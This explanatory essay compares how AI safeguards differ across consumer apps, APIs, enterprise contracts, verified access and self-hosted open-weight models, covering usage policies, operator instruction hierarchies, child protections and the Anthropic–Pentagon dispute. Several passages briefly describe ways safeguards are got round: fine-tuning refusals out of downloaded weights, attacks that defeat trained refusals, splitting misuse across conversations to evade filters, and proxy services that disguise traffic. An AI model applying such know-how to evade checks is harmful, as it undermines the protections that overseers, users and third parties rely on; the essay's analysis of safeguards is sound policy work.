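# Unequal safeguards across consumer apps, business access and self-hosted AI models

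## Ways of reaching an AI model and where safeguards sit

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Training sets the weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that they capture what the model has learned. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and change it. Everyone else has to send requests to a computer that holds them, and the owner of that computer can read a request, refuse it, or block the sender.

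People can reach an AI model by several routes, and the same model, or nearly the same one, can have quite different safeguards depending on the route. A safeguard here is anything that limits harmful use, from a model's training to a clause in a contract. A consumer app is a chatbot or similar product that the model's developer runs for the general public. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to the model, and a company that builds its own product this way is an operator. Large customers often negotiate an enterprise or government contract with its own terms. Verified access gives looser safeguards to people or organisations that prove who they are and what work they do. Some developers publish a model's weights for download ("open weights"), which allows self-hosting, where users run the model on hardware they own or rent and the developer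 never sees the requests.

These routes are recent. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version, then in May adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions over time so that people could study each one first. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that other researchers could reproduce the work, so withholding the model mostly delayed wider access. It released the full weights that November, and later told a US government agency that it had seen no significant misuse before doing so. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 only through an API. It gave revenue as its first reason. It also said, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, that a company can adjust API access if harmful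 uses turn up, but cannot do so with an open release. Other companies released their models' weights. Stability AI published those of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 to anyone who accepted its licence, a few months after the weights of its predecessor had leaked.

### One request along five routes

Suppose a programmer gives an AI model the code for an online shop's login page and asks whether it has a security flaw and how an attacker would exploit it. Programmers ask this every day for good reasons, but a thief could ask it in the same words. The request is therefore dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends.

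In a consumer app, a user's question goes to the developer's servers, where the model receives the developer's standing instructions before any user's message. A classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks requests and answers, may check both the question and the reply. When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards so that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer questions on some topics instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Whether or not the user gets an answer, the exchange is tied to an account, and the developer can compare it with that account's other requests.

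If the programmer uses a code-review tool from a small software firm, the firm's software adds its own instructions to the question and sends it through the API. The developer's classifiers can still scan the question, but the account belongs to the firm, so the developer often cannot tell the firm's customers apart. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in a report on safeguards that such a firm can run classifiers and monitor its own users. Whether it does is largely up to the firm and its contract.

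A programmer at a bank might reach the same model under a contract, perhaps through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Such a contract can include zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the customer's requests or the model's answers. The provider can then check each request as it arrives but cannot later review a month of them.

If the programmer tests security for a living, their employer can apply for verified access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The programmer's question might trigger a safeguard in Fable but get a full answer from Mythos.

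Finally, the programmer can download a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, published in August 2025, takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop can have. The question stays on the programmer's machine. The model may still refuse to answer, because OpenAI trained it to refuse some things, but no classifier checks the question unless the programmer installs one. A determined user can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

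### Six places for a safeguard

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists five current safeguard practices. Two act on the model (filtering its training data and training it further afterwards), two act on its deployment (monitoring and access control), and the fifth, testing before release, informs the other four. For comparing ways of reaching a model, it helps to group safeguards by where they sit: in the model's weights, on a server, or in written rules.

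Two safeguards are built into a model's weights and are copied with them. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to screen out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and that errors are hard to avoid in datasets this large. The developer can also train the model to refuse, partly by attacking it and then training it on the attacks that worked. Trained refusals can fail even when nobody changes the weights, and the same report describes one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

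Operator instructions, classifiers and account monitoring all need someone to run a server between the user and the model. Operator instructions carry weight because the developer trains the model to rank instructions by their source. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It separates root-level rules from defaults that operators or users can override. OpenAI also trained its gpt-oss models to rank the system's message above the operator's and the operator's above the user's, but a person who runs one on a home computer writes all three.

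Classifiers and monitoring catch different things. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A filter that looks at one exchange at a time can miss misuse spread over several conversations. In the report's example, a car thief asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch on an older car, and in another which wires the switch connects. Either question alone could come from someone repairing their own car. Only a system that looks across an account's history has much chance of connecting them.

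The remaining safeguards are contracts and licences. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its terms by closing an account, but it can enforce a licence on downloaded weights only through the courts. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Many open-weight models lack a clear prohibition. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), their use policies are often missing or non-binding, and their licences frequently conflict with the restrictions stated alongside them.

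The table sets out who controls each safeguard on each route. "Developer" means the company that trained the model.

| Safeguard | Consumer app | API | Enterprise or government contract | Verified access | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, until release |
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer; customers can alter the model where fine-tuning is on offer | Developer | Developer | Developer, until release; the user can then remove them |
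| Operator instructions | Developer | Operator, within the developer's limits | Customer, within the developer's limits | Customer, within wider limits | Whoever runs the model |
| Classifiers | Developer | Developer; the operator can add its own | Developer; the customer can add its own | Developer, which loosens some of them | Whoever runs the model, if anyone |
| Account monitoring | Developer sees the user's account | Developer sees the operator's account; the operator sees its users | Depends on what the contract lets the developer keep | Developer, which knows who the customer is | Nobody, unless the host sets it up |
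| Contract or licence | Developer can close the account | Developer can cut off the operator | Developer can suspend service under negotiated terms | Developer can withdraw approval | Developer writes the licence but has no switch |

The developer loses most of its control in the last column. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a developer can do if it hasn't published the weights: update the filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the whole system down. None of these measures affects a downloaded copy.

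### Why the routes do not form a ladder

Self-hosting gives the developer the least control. The other columns in the table do not follow a steady order from strict safeguards for ordinary people to looser ones for large companies.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days by default on every platform that offers the company's most capable models, including the big cloud services, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. A bank that had zero data retention with an older Claude model was therefore watched more closely when it moved to a newer one. Consumer plans did not change, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. One of the company's reasons for the requirement is that criminals steal business customers' login credentials, and a thief on a legitimate account is hard to spot without watching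 the traffic.

Business customers then regained some privacy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, with a phased start in autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can have zero data retention for these models. The real-time classifiers and the usage policy still apply to all their traffic, so a bank with zero data retention has the same filters as everyone else but leaves fewer records. These are Anthropic's rules, and other providers' rules may well differ.

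"Strict" can mean that the model refuses more, that the provider keeps and reviews more data, or that fewer people get in, and a single route can be strict in one of these senses and lax in another. With verified access, the model answers more, but the developer knows far more about who is asking. An operator building on an API can be stricter than any consumer app, for example by offering a homework helper that declines everything except homework. Self-hosting gives users more freedom but less capable models. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, a gap that is small by most standards but matters to somebody attempting a hard cyberattack.

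### Protecting other people and protecting the user

Safeguards also differ in whom they protect. OpenAI writes of preventing "serious harm to our users or others", and harm to each group needs to be considered separately. Rules against help with weapons, hacking or sexual deepfakes (fabricated intimate images of real people) protect people outside the conversation, while rules about self-harm, and most rules about children, protect the user.

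When people other than the user are at risk, a user stopped by a safeguard may have wanted the harmful output and now has a reason to look for it elsewhere. A strict app then protects those people only to the extent that the alternatives are worse, more expensive or harder to use. Added difficulty does help. Bengio and colleagues note that when hosting sites take down a model, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier, although motivated ones can still find a copy.

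When the user is the one at risk, they have often come for something else, such as company or help with schoolwork, and the danger develops during the conversation. They probably aren't looking for a laxer model, so a good safeguard in the app they already use can protect them even if unguarded models are easy to download. But a safeguard that bluntly refuses may end the one conversation in which a distressed person would have accepted a referral to help. A provider can give children special treatment only if it or another company in the chain can tell that they are children, which is harder when they reach the model through another company's app.

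An adult can reasonably waive a safeguard that exists for their own protection, and a hospital's tool for doctors has good reason to discuss lethal doses. But a customer cannot waive a stranger's protection against a cyberattack, so a provider that loosens safeguards there needs another justification, such as proof of the customer's identity and work. Protecting users and protecting others sometimes overlap. For example, a teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate is both a child using the product and a danger to another child.

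How much the placement of safeguards matters depends on displacement and marginal risk. Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another place, tool or method after somebody restricts the first one. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. OpenAI relied on the idea of marginal risk when it published gpt-oss. On most of its biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to a version of the larger gpt-oss model that OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound into a large one over successive releases.

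If a developer tightens safeguards on its consumer app while looser routes stay open, it might prevent harm, or it might push harmful use to routes with less oversight and inconvenience everyone who stays on the app. Whether unequal safeguards reduce total harm depends on which of these happens for each kind of harm.

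## What the written rules allow each kind of customer

Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their usage policies in November 2026. Each company now has one list of banned uses as the starting point for all its customers, whether they have a free account or a negotiated contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, covers people who use its apps, businesses on the API, customers who get Claude through a cloud company or reseller, and the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all of its services.

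Some of the companies' other documents do differ by product. Anthropic has one set of terms for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and another for businesses on the API or its Team and Enterprise plans. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add conditions for particular products. For example, hospitals that buy ChatGPT for Healthcare may not use it to analyse medical images. But most of the variation between customers comes from duties attached to certain uses and from exceptions that a company grants on request.

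### Bigger differences between companies than between routes

Both companies ban help with weapons, fraud, child sexual abuse, promoting suicide and making intimate images without consent. They disagree on some other uses, and a customer who dislikes one company's rule can often avoid it by switching companies but not by switching plans.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Bans it without the system owner's authorisation | Bans compromising another's system |
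| Sexual content involving adults | Bans it on every route | Has no general ban; lists non-consensual content and exposure of minors |
| Political campaigning | Bans deception, voter suppression and fake sources | Bans campaigning and lobbying |
| Real-money gambling | Has no specific ban | Bans it |
| Advice in fields such as law and medicine | Requires review by a qualified person | Requires a licensed professional's involvement in tools that advise others |
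| Training other models on outputs | Requires authorisation | Bans it for substitutes for its own models, unless an agreement permits it |
| Passing on direct access to the model | Bans unauthorised resale and proxying | Requires approval |

A campaign consultant who wants to write honest leaflets can use Claude on any ordinary plan, but OpenAI's policy rules out campaign work on all its plans. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy* (2024) barred everyone from promoting a candidate, party or issue. In August 2025 the company announced narrower rules that allowed political writing and policy research but still barred targeting individual voters. The November 2026 policy drops the blanket ban on such targeting, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. At each stage, the same rule applied to private individuals and companies.

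Anthropic also gathered its rules on fake accounts and disguised sources into one section. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The abusers included large organisations, which is a reason not to assume an account is safe just because a business holds it.

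Under Anthropic's policy, the programmer who asks about flaws in a shop's login page may search for them only if they own the system or have the owner's permission. This rule is the same in the app and on the API. But the question may contain no evidence of permission, so a classifier can block an allowed request or pass a banned one. Anthropic now acknowledges in its policy that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules. Customers can apply to its verification programmes for adjusted safeguards on cybersecurity and the life sciences.

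Anthropic has also changed when it may act against an account. Under the previous version it could restrict access if it learned of a violation, and now it can do so if it suspects one. Rijo notes that it also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. These changes give Anthropic more room to act early and customers less certainty, and they again apply to all customers. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary, and lets users appeal.

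### Extra duties for companies that advise or judge people

Operators often have more obligations than people chatting in the app. Both companies require every operator to follow the general list, and they add duties for products that affect a person's health, money, job or legal position.

Anthropic lists eleven areas in which these duties apply, including medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing, employment and immigration. If Claude recommends a decision about an individual in one of them, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. Advice to an individual who might rely on it needs the same review. The customer must also tell the individual clearly that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name Claude.

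For a year, these duties appeared to have a gap. The 2024 policy had required human review of material provided to consumers or the general public, and of decisions about an individual. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then stated that the high-risk requirements applied when outputs were consumer-facing, "and not for business to business interactions". If a software firm sold employers a tool that ranks job applications, only the employer would see the ranking. Read literally, the update could exempt this tool, even though it might keep an applicant from getting a job.

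The 2026 text closes that gap for most decisions about individuals. Its requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, and the entry on employment expressly includes screening, ranking and rejecting candidates. The requirements now apply whether the software firm's customer is an employer or a member of the public. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Anthropic maintains that the duties themselves have not changed. The two main duties, review and disclosure, are the same, but their scope is wider than the company described in August 2025.

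Anthropic still exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation, so an employer could have Claude summarise 300 applications and have a recruiter read only the summaries. A poor summary could get an applicant rejected even though Claude ranked no one. The exemption is understandable, because a rule that treated every summary as a hiring decision would cover much ordinary office work. Anthropic also lets customers act without human review on some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. It has also removed automatically published journalism, which the 2024 policy classed as high-risk, from the high-risk list.

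The policy has new rules for customers who use Claude to control equipment that could injure somebody. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on things like speed or dose must not depend on the model's output. A company using Claude to run a warehouse robot has to meet these conditions, but they don't affect somebody who uses the app to write a letter.

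OpenAI also bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as employment, housing, credit and medicine. Under its rule on professional advice, a company may not offer others a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule does not cover a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease, because the tenant is not offering a tool to anyone. Anthropic's text is less clear about a person who asks Claude about their own symptoms, because its duties fall on users who provide recommendations and it contains little about users who only receive them.

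OpenAI's written rule on medical advice is stricter for a company with an API account than for a person using the app. A start-up that builds a symptom checker on the API may need a clinician to approve each answer, but a person can describe the same symptoms to ChatGPT and get a reply straight away. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. There is a decent argument for the stricter rule, since the start-up chooses to present itself as a source of medical advice and its customers may trust it more as a result, but many people treat a general chatbot as a source of medical advice too.

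Anthropic also requires operators of consumer-facing chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, and it has additional guidelines for products that serve minors. Operators are responsible for the actions of any agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through browsers and other tools) that they deploy. As Cornelißen remarks, this means they cannot use the excuse that an agent acted of its own accord.

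### How OpenAI dropped approval and partly brought it back

According to the changelog attached to its usage policies, OpenAI judged API customers' products one at a time before it relied on one general list. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts, and the following month it published detailed requirements for individual types of product. By March 2022 it called the process "App Review".

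OpenAI then gave up this control in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

Approval and monitoring catch different problems. A reviewer can ask who a product is for and how its maker plans to respond to misuse, and monitoring may never reveal either. But an applicant can describe a harmless product and build a different one, which only monitoring is likely to expose. Reviewing each product also takes staff time, delays honest developers, and would have been hard to sustain with anything near today's number of customers.

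After 2022 OpenAI mostly simplified its usage rules. In February 2023 it merged its rules on content with its rules on types of application. It added more guidance for individual services in January 2024, and in October 2025 it adopted one set of policies for all its products. A single set is easier to understand, and it gives customers no reason to choose one of the company's products over another for its looser wording. It also has to be fairly general, because the same sentence must make sense for a teenager's homework and an insurer's claims system.

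In November 2026 OpenAI brought back prior approval for customers with national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes, and for "model-access intermediaries", which are services that let third parties use OpenAI's models directly. A website that sells access to dozens of companies' models through a single account would presumably count as an intermediary. OpenAI exempts applications that use its models to power their own features, so a travel site that uses an OpenAI model to answer questions about hotels would not count.

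OpenAI does not explain the rule in its changelog, but the likely reason is that an intermediary's customers can send almost any request, while OpenAI may see only the intermediary's account. Someone OpenAI has banned could return that way, and a rival could collect large numbers of answers to train its own model. The same revision spelled out OpenAI's ban on such training in much more detail. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale of Claude, including services that send other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. These services make business traffic look like an individual's, so any difference in treatment between the two becomes easy to evade.

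Published rules also do not fully cover every customer. Under OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, so a large customer may have permissions that the public cannot see.

### Google's adjustable filters and two kinds of licence

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy covers both the Gemini app and the Gemini API, but the two offer very different safeguards. In 2025, Google's documentation for API developers described four adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Developers could set each filter to block more or less, or turn it off, while users of the Gemini app had no such controls. For newer models, the default setting blocked nothing in these categories, although Google kept separate protections that developers could not adjust, including those against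 material endangering children.

A developer who used Gemini to write threats broke Google's prohibited use policy even if the filters were turned off. But a developer building a tool for content moderators, which has to process threats, could reasonably want to turn off the harassment filter. Google's terms were stricter for API developers in at least one respect. They barred apps likely to attract under-18s, while Google offered its own Gemini app to teenagers.

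The written rules for downloadable models can be much looser. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard licence for open-source software, with a brief usage policy that asks users to obey the law. As Özcan and colleagues explain, licences of this type deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular applications. An online casino or a political campaign that OpenAI would turn away under the universal policy for its hosted services can lawfully build on gpt-oss if its activities are legal where it operates.

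Meta's licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, looks more like a hosted service's policy. It bans a list of uses, including military ones, though Meta had announced an exception in late 2024 for US national security agencies and their contractors. It also treats customers unequally in ways that have little to do with safety. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need a separate licence from Meta. The Llama 4 licence also withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union.

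Legislation also treats the routes unequally. The EU AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document their models for regulators and companies that build on them. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences with conditions such as a threshold on user numbers, which seems to disqualify Llama's licence. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems ends when somebody markets one for a high-risk use such as hiring. The EU's voluntary code of practice, however, covers both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that it recognises how hard it is to monitor a model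 after an open release and puts more weight on safeguards beforehand. They add that China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both kinds of model.

### Exceptions for governments

Governments can sometimes have the prohibitions themselves changed, which other customers usually cannot. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. A private arms manufacturer has no equivalent clause. The government clause, which had the same wording in the 2024 policy, does not specify the customers or any prohibition that Anthropic would refuse to relax.

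OpenAI's exception is broader because the company can exempt any "specific partner" from some restrictions, case by case, after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. It is also more detailed about national security and law enforcement customers, who must additionally satisfy published principles. In those principles, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade legal obligations and oversight.

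Within these limits, OpenAI does not categorically exclude intelligence work or offensive military operations, and it allows uses related to choosing targets, with closer scrutiny. Appropriate human judgment does not require a person to approve every action. People could, for example, decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, and for how long. OpenAI expects its decisions to set precedents, as in case law, but it promises to share them with "the company", so outsiders may see only the resulting changes to the principles.

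Anthropic's general policy bans battlefield management and software for targeting or fire control. A government contract could relax either ban, so in practice the limits depend on the particular contract. In early 2026, the terms of one such contract led to a public fight.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute was over two restrictions that Anthropic kept after loosening others for the US military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, describes them as contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

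In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

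OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the department. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the two added language on 2 March to make explicit that its tools would not be used for domestic surveillance of US persons. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI emphasised technical control, saying in a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* that it kept "full discretion" over its safeguards, would run the models only in the cloud, and would have its own cleared staff involved.

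It is hard to tell how much the two companies' positions differed. Both objected to domestic mass surveillance, but OpenAI's published wording on it is tied to existing law, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the government considered the use lawful. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract, which left the public to take the company's assurances on trust. The complaint is fair, because snippets are not enough for readers to compare the two defence contracts clause by clause, as they can with the usage policies.

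Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by the department or its contractors, posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

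On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also argued that the ruling conflicts with a decision by a federal court in northern California on a parallel designation. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the September ruling stands unless the court grants it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

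After Anthropic refused to accept an "all lawful uses" term, the department excluded the company. If the courts uphold the exclusion, other developers that supply the government will find it harder to insist on limits stricter than the law. An agency that wants no outside control could also run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Are the rules for the API looser?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's written prohibitions apply both in their consumer apps and through the API. The common claim that AI companies allow more through the API is therefore mostly wrong about these two companies' written prohibitions. Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content, for example, applies both to a company that runs an adult fiction site and to a person writing for their own amusement. Operators also have extra duties on matters such as professional advice and decisions about individuals.

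The claim is much more accurate as a description of defaults. Google's API filters are the clearest case, since developers could switch off protections that users of the app could not. OpenAI's service terms also address API customers who disable or ignore optional safety features. Under those terms, these customers can lose OpenAI's promise to cover claims that an output infringed someone's intellectual property. That gives a company a financial reason to leave the features on, but it doesn't directly help a stranger harmed in some other way.

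Enforcement probably differs too, though the policies contain no figures on it. OpenAI can suspend a person's ChatGPT account without affecting anyone else. But if one customer of a large software company breaks the rules through the API, cutting off the company would also block thousands of innocent users, so OpenAI has reason to ask the company to deal with the offender. The outcome then depends on whether the company can identify that person and cares enough to act.

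## Protection of children and vulnerable users in apps built by other companies

The written bans still apply when other companies use a model in their products, but many of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers are features of the app, and an operator that buys access to the same model doesn't get them automatically. The operator also writes instructions that change how the model behaves, so the same model can be cautious in a tutoring app and reckless in a companion app.

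### How an operator's instructions change a model

Suppose a company sells a talking bear. A microphone picks up the child's question, software turns it into text, and the company's server sends the text to OpenAI along with the company's instructions. The model receives a list of messages, each labelled with its source. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI described five levels of authority for instructions. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. The instructions of the operator, here the toy company, rank third, and the user's rank fourth. Guidelines rank last, and even hints in the conversation can override them.

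The model is supposed to gather every instruction that might apply and drop any that conflicts with a higher-level one. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. If the toy company has told the bear never to discuss weapons and a child says guns are allowed today, the bear should still decline to discuss them, because the company has more authority than the child. Even if the company has told the bear it may discuss anything, root rules should still stop it from producing sexual content about children.

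Most problems with toys fall between these two cases. No root rule forbids explaining how to light a match. The explanation is harmless to an adult but dangerous to a four-year-old, and the model may not have the listener's age. OpenAI acknowledged in the Spec that in API applications a model cannot tell whether there is a user separate from the operator. If the operator tells the model only that it is a cheerful bear, the model has to infer the listener's age from the word "bear" and from whatever the child says. An operator that thinks of this problem can fix it by adding a sentence about who is listening and a list of subjects to avoid.

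OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Operators still direct their own applications within OpenAI's boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He noted that, in explaining the purpose of root rules, OpenAI now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on private information and breaking the law. He thought this was a mistake, though he found most of the key elements in both versions.

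In the 2025 text, OpenAI justified giving operators broad latitude partly by arguing that an operator that restricted its users too much would lose them to competitors. That is a reasonable answer to worries about overly strict operators, but a much weaker one to worries about lax operators whose users are small children, because a parent in a shop cannot see how a toy will behave an hour into a conversation.

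### Protections that stay in the developer's app

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, ChatGPT should take extra care over self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous activities, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. To identify teenagers, OpenAI uses the age people give at sign-up, and it has added a system that predicts age from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. If OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teenage settings and lets adults prove their age.

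This kind of prediction needs an account with a history, so OpenAI has little to base it on when a toy company sends thousands of children's questions through one API account. The other protections are similarly limited because each depends on a screen, an account or a relationship that the operator controls.

| Protection | In ChatGPT | In a product built on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Age | OpenAI predicts it and treats doubtful cases as teenagers | The operator has to find out and tell the model |
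| Parental controls | A parent can link accounts and change settings | Only if the operator builds them |
| Crisis help | The app shows local helplines | The model may suggest help, but the operator has to add the helpline feature |
| Long sessions | The app reminds users to take breaks | Only if the operator adds reminders |

Monitoring extends to the API, but usually only the operator can see that a particular child is getting worse across conversations.

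OpenAI has also made some promises only for its own consumer products, including that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encouraged operators to follow the same principle but did not require it, reasoning that it might not make sense in every case. That reasoning holds for a program that sorts invoices, but is harder to defend for a companion app whose users may be suicidal.

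OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced a set of optional, prewritten policies that operators can give to gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable classifier model. The policies cover six subjects, including graphic sexual content, dangerous challenges and romantic or violent role-play. None is specifically about suicide or self-harm, although OpenAI lists both among the areas where it has ChatGPT take extra care with teenagers. OpenAI described the policies as a starting point that does not reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards.

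Anthropic bars under-18s from its own apps. SQ Magazine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic can now ask existing users for proof of age if something suggests they are younger. But it lets other companies build products for children on Claude, so children may use Claude only through those products.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, these companies should add safeguards such as age verification, content filtering, and ways to monitor and report problems, and they must obey children's privacy law. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. Anthropic promises periodic audits.

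Under the usage policy, products serving minors "must comply" with the guidelines, but the guidelines mostly use "should" and list measures that the safeguards "may include". If an operator has a high violation rate and has not adopted the recommendations, Anthropic may ask it to do so, and may close the account if it refuses. An operator could therefore launch a children's product with weak safeguards and hear from Anthropic only after its violation rate is high.

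Both companies' technical advice on child safety also mostly addresses a different danger. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* focuses on child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* is mostly about detecting and reporting it. That advice helps an operator catch adults who exploit children, but it is little help to a toymaker whose bear tells a child where to find knives.

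### Tests through the API and tests in the app

In February 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, published a test of five leading models on questions that voters might ask. The testers sent each model 26 questions through an API. Panels that included election officials rated the 130 answers and judged about half of them inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2, for example, described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California.

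Meta objected that the public did not use Llama 2 that way. It said it had put the same questions to Meta AI, its consumer assistant, and that most of the replies directed people to election authorities. Meta was right that the test could not measure what users of its assistant saw. But if the assistant did give better answers, people using another company's product built on Llama 2 were getting worse ones unless that company had added its own protections.

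In October 2025, OpenAI made much the same objection to a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group had sent 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and self-harm to two OpenAI models. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of the older GPT-4o's. OpenAI said that the group had used the API, and that ChatGPT had additional safeguards, including some added since the test.

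Neither test shows how large the gap between app and API is. Measuring it would require sending the same prompts to the same version of a model through both routes in the same week, with enough repetitions to allow for chance. The election researchers tested only the API, and Meta replied without providing comparable scores. The 2025 test compared two models through one route. Together they show only that companies themselves expect their apps to be safer than their APIs.

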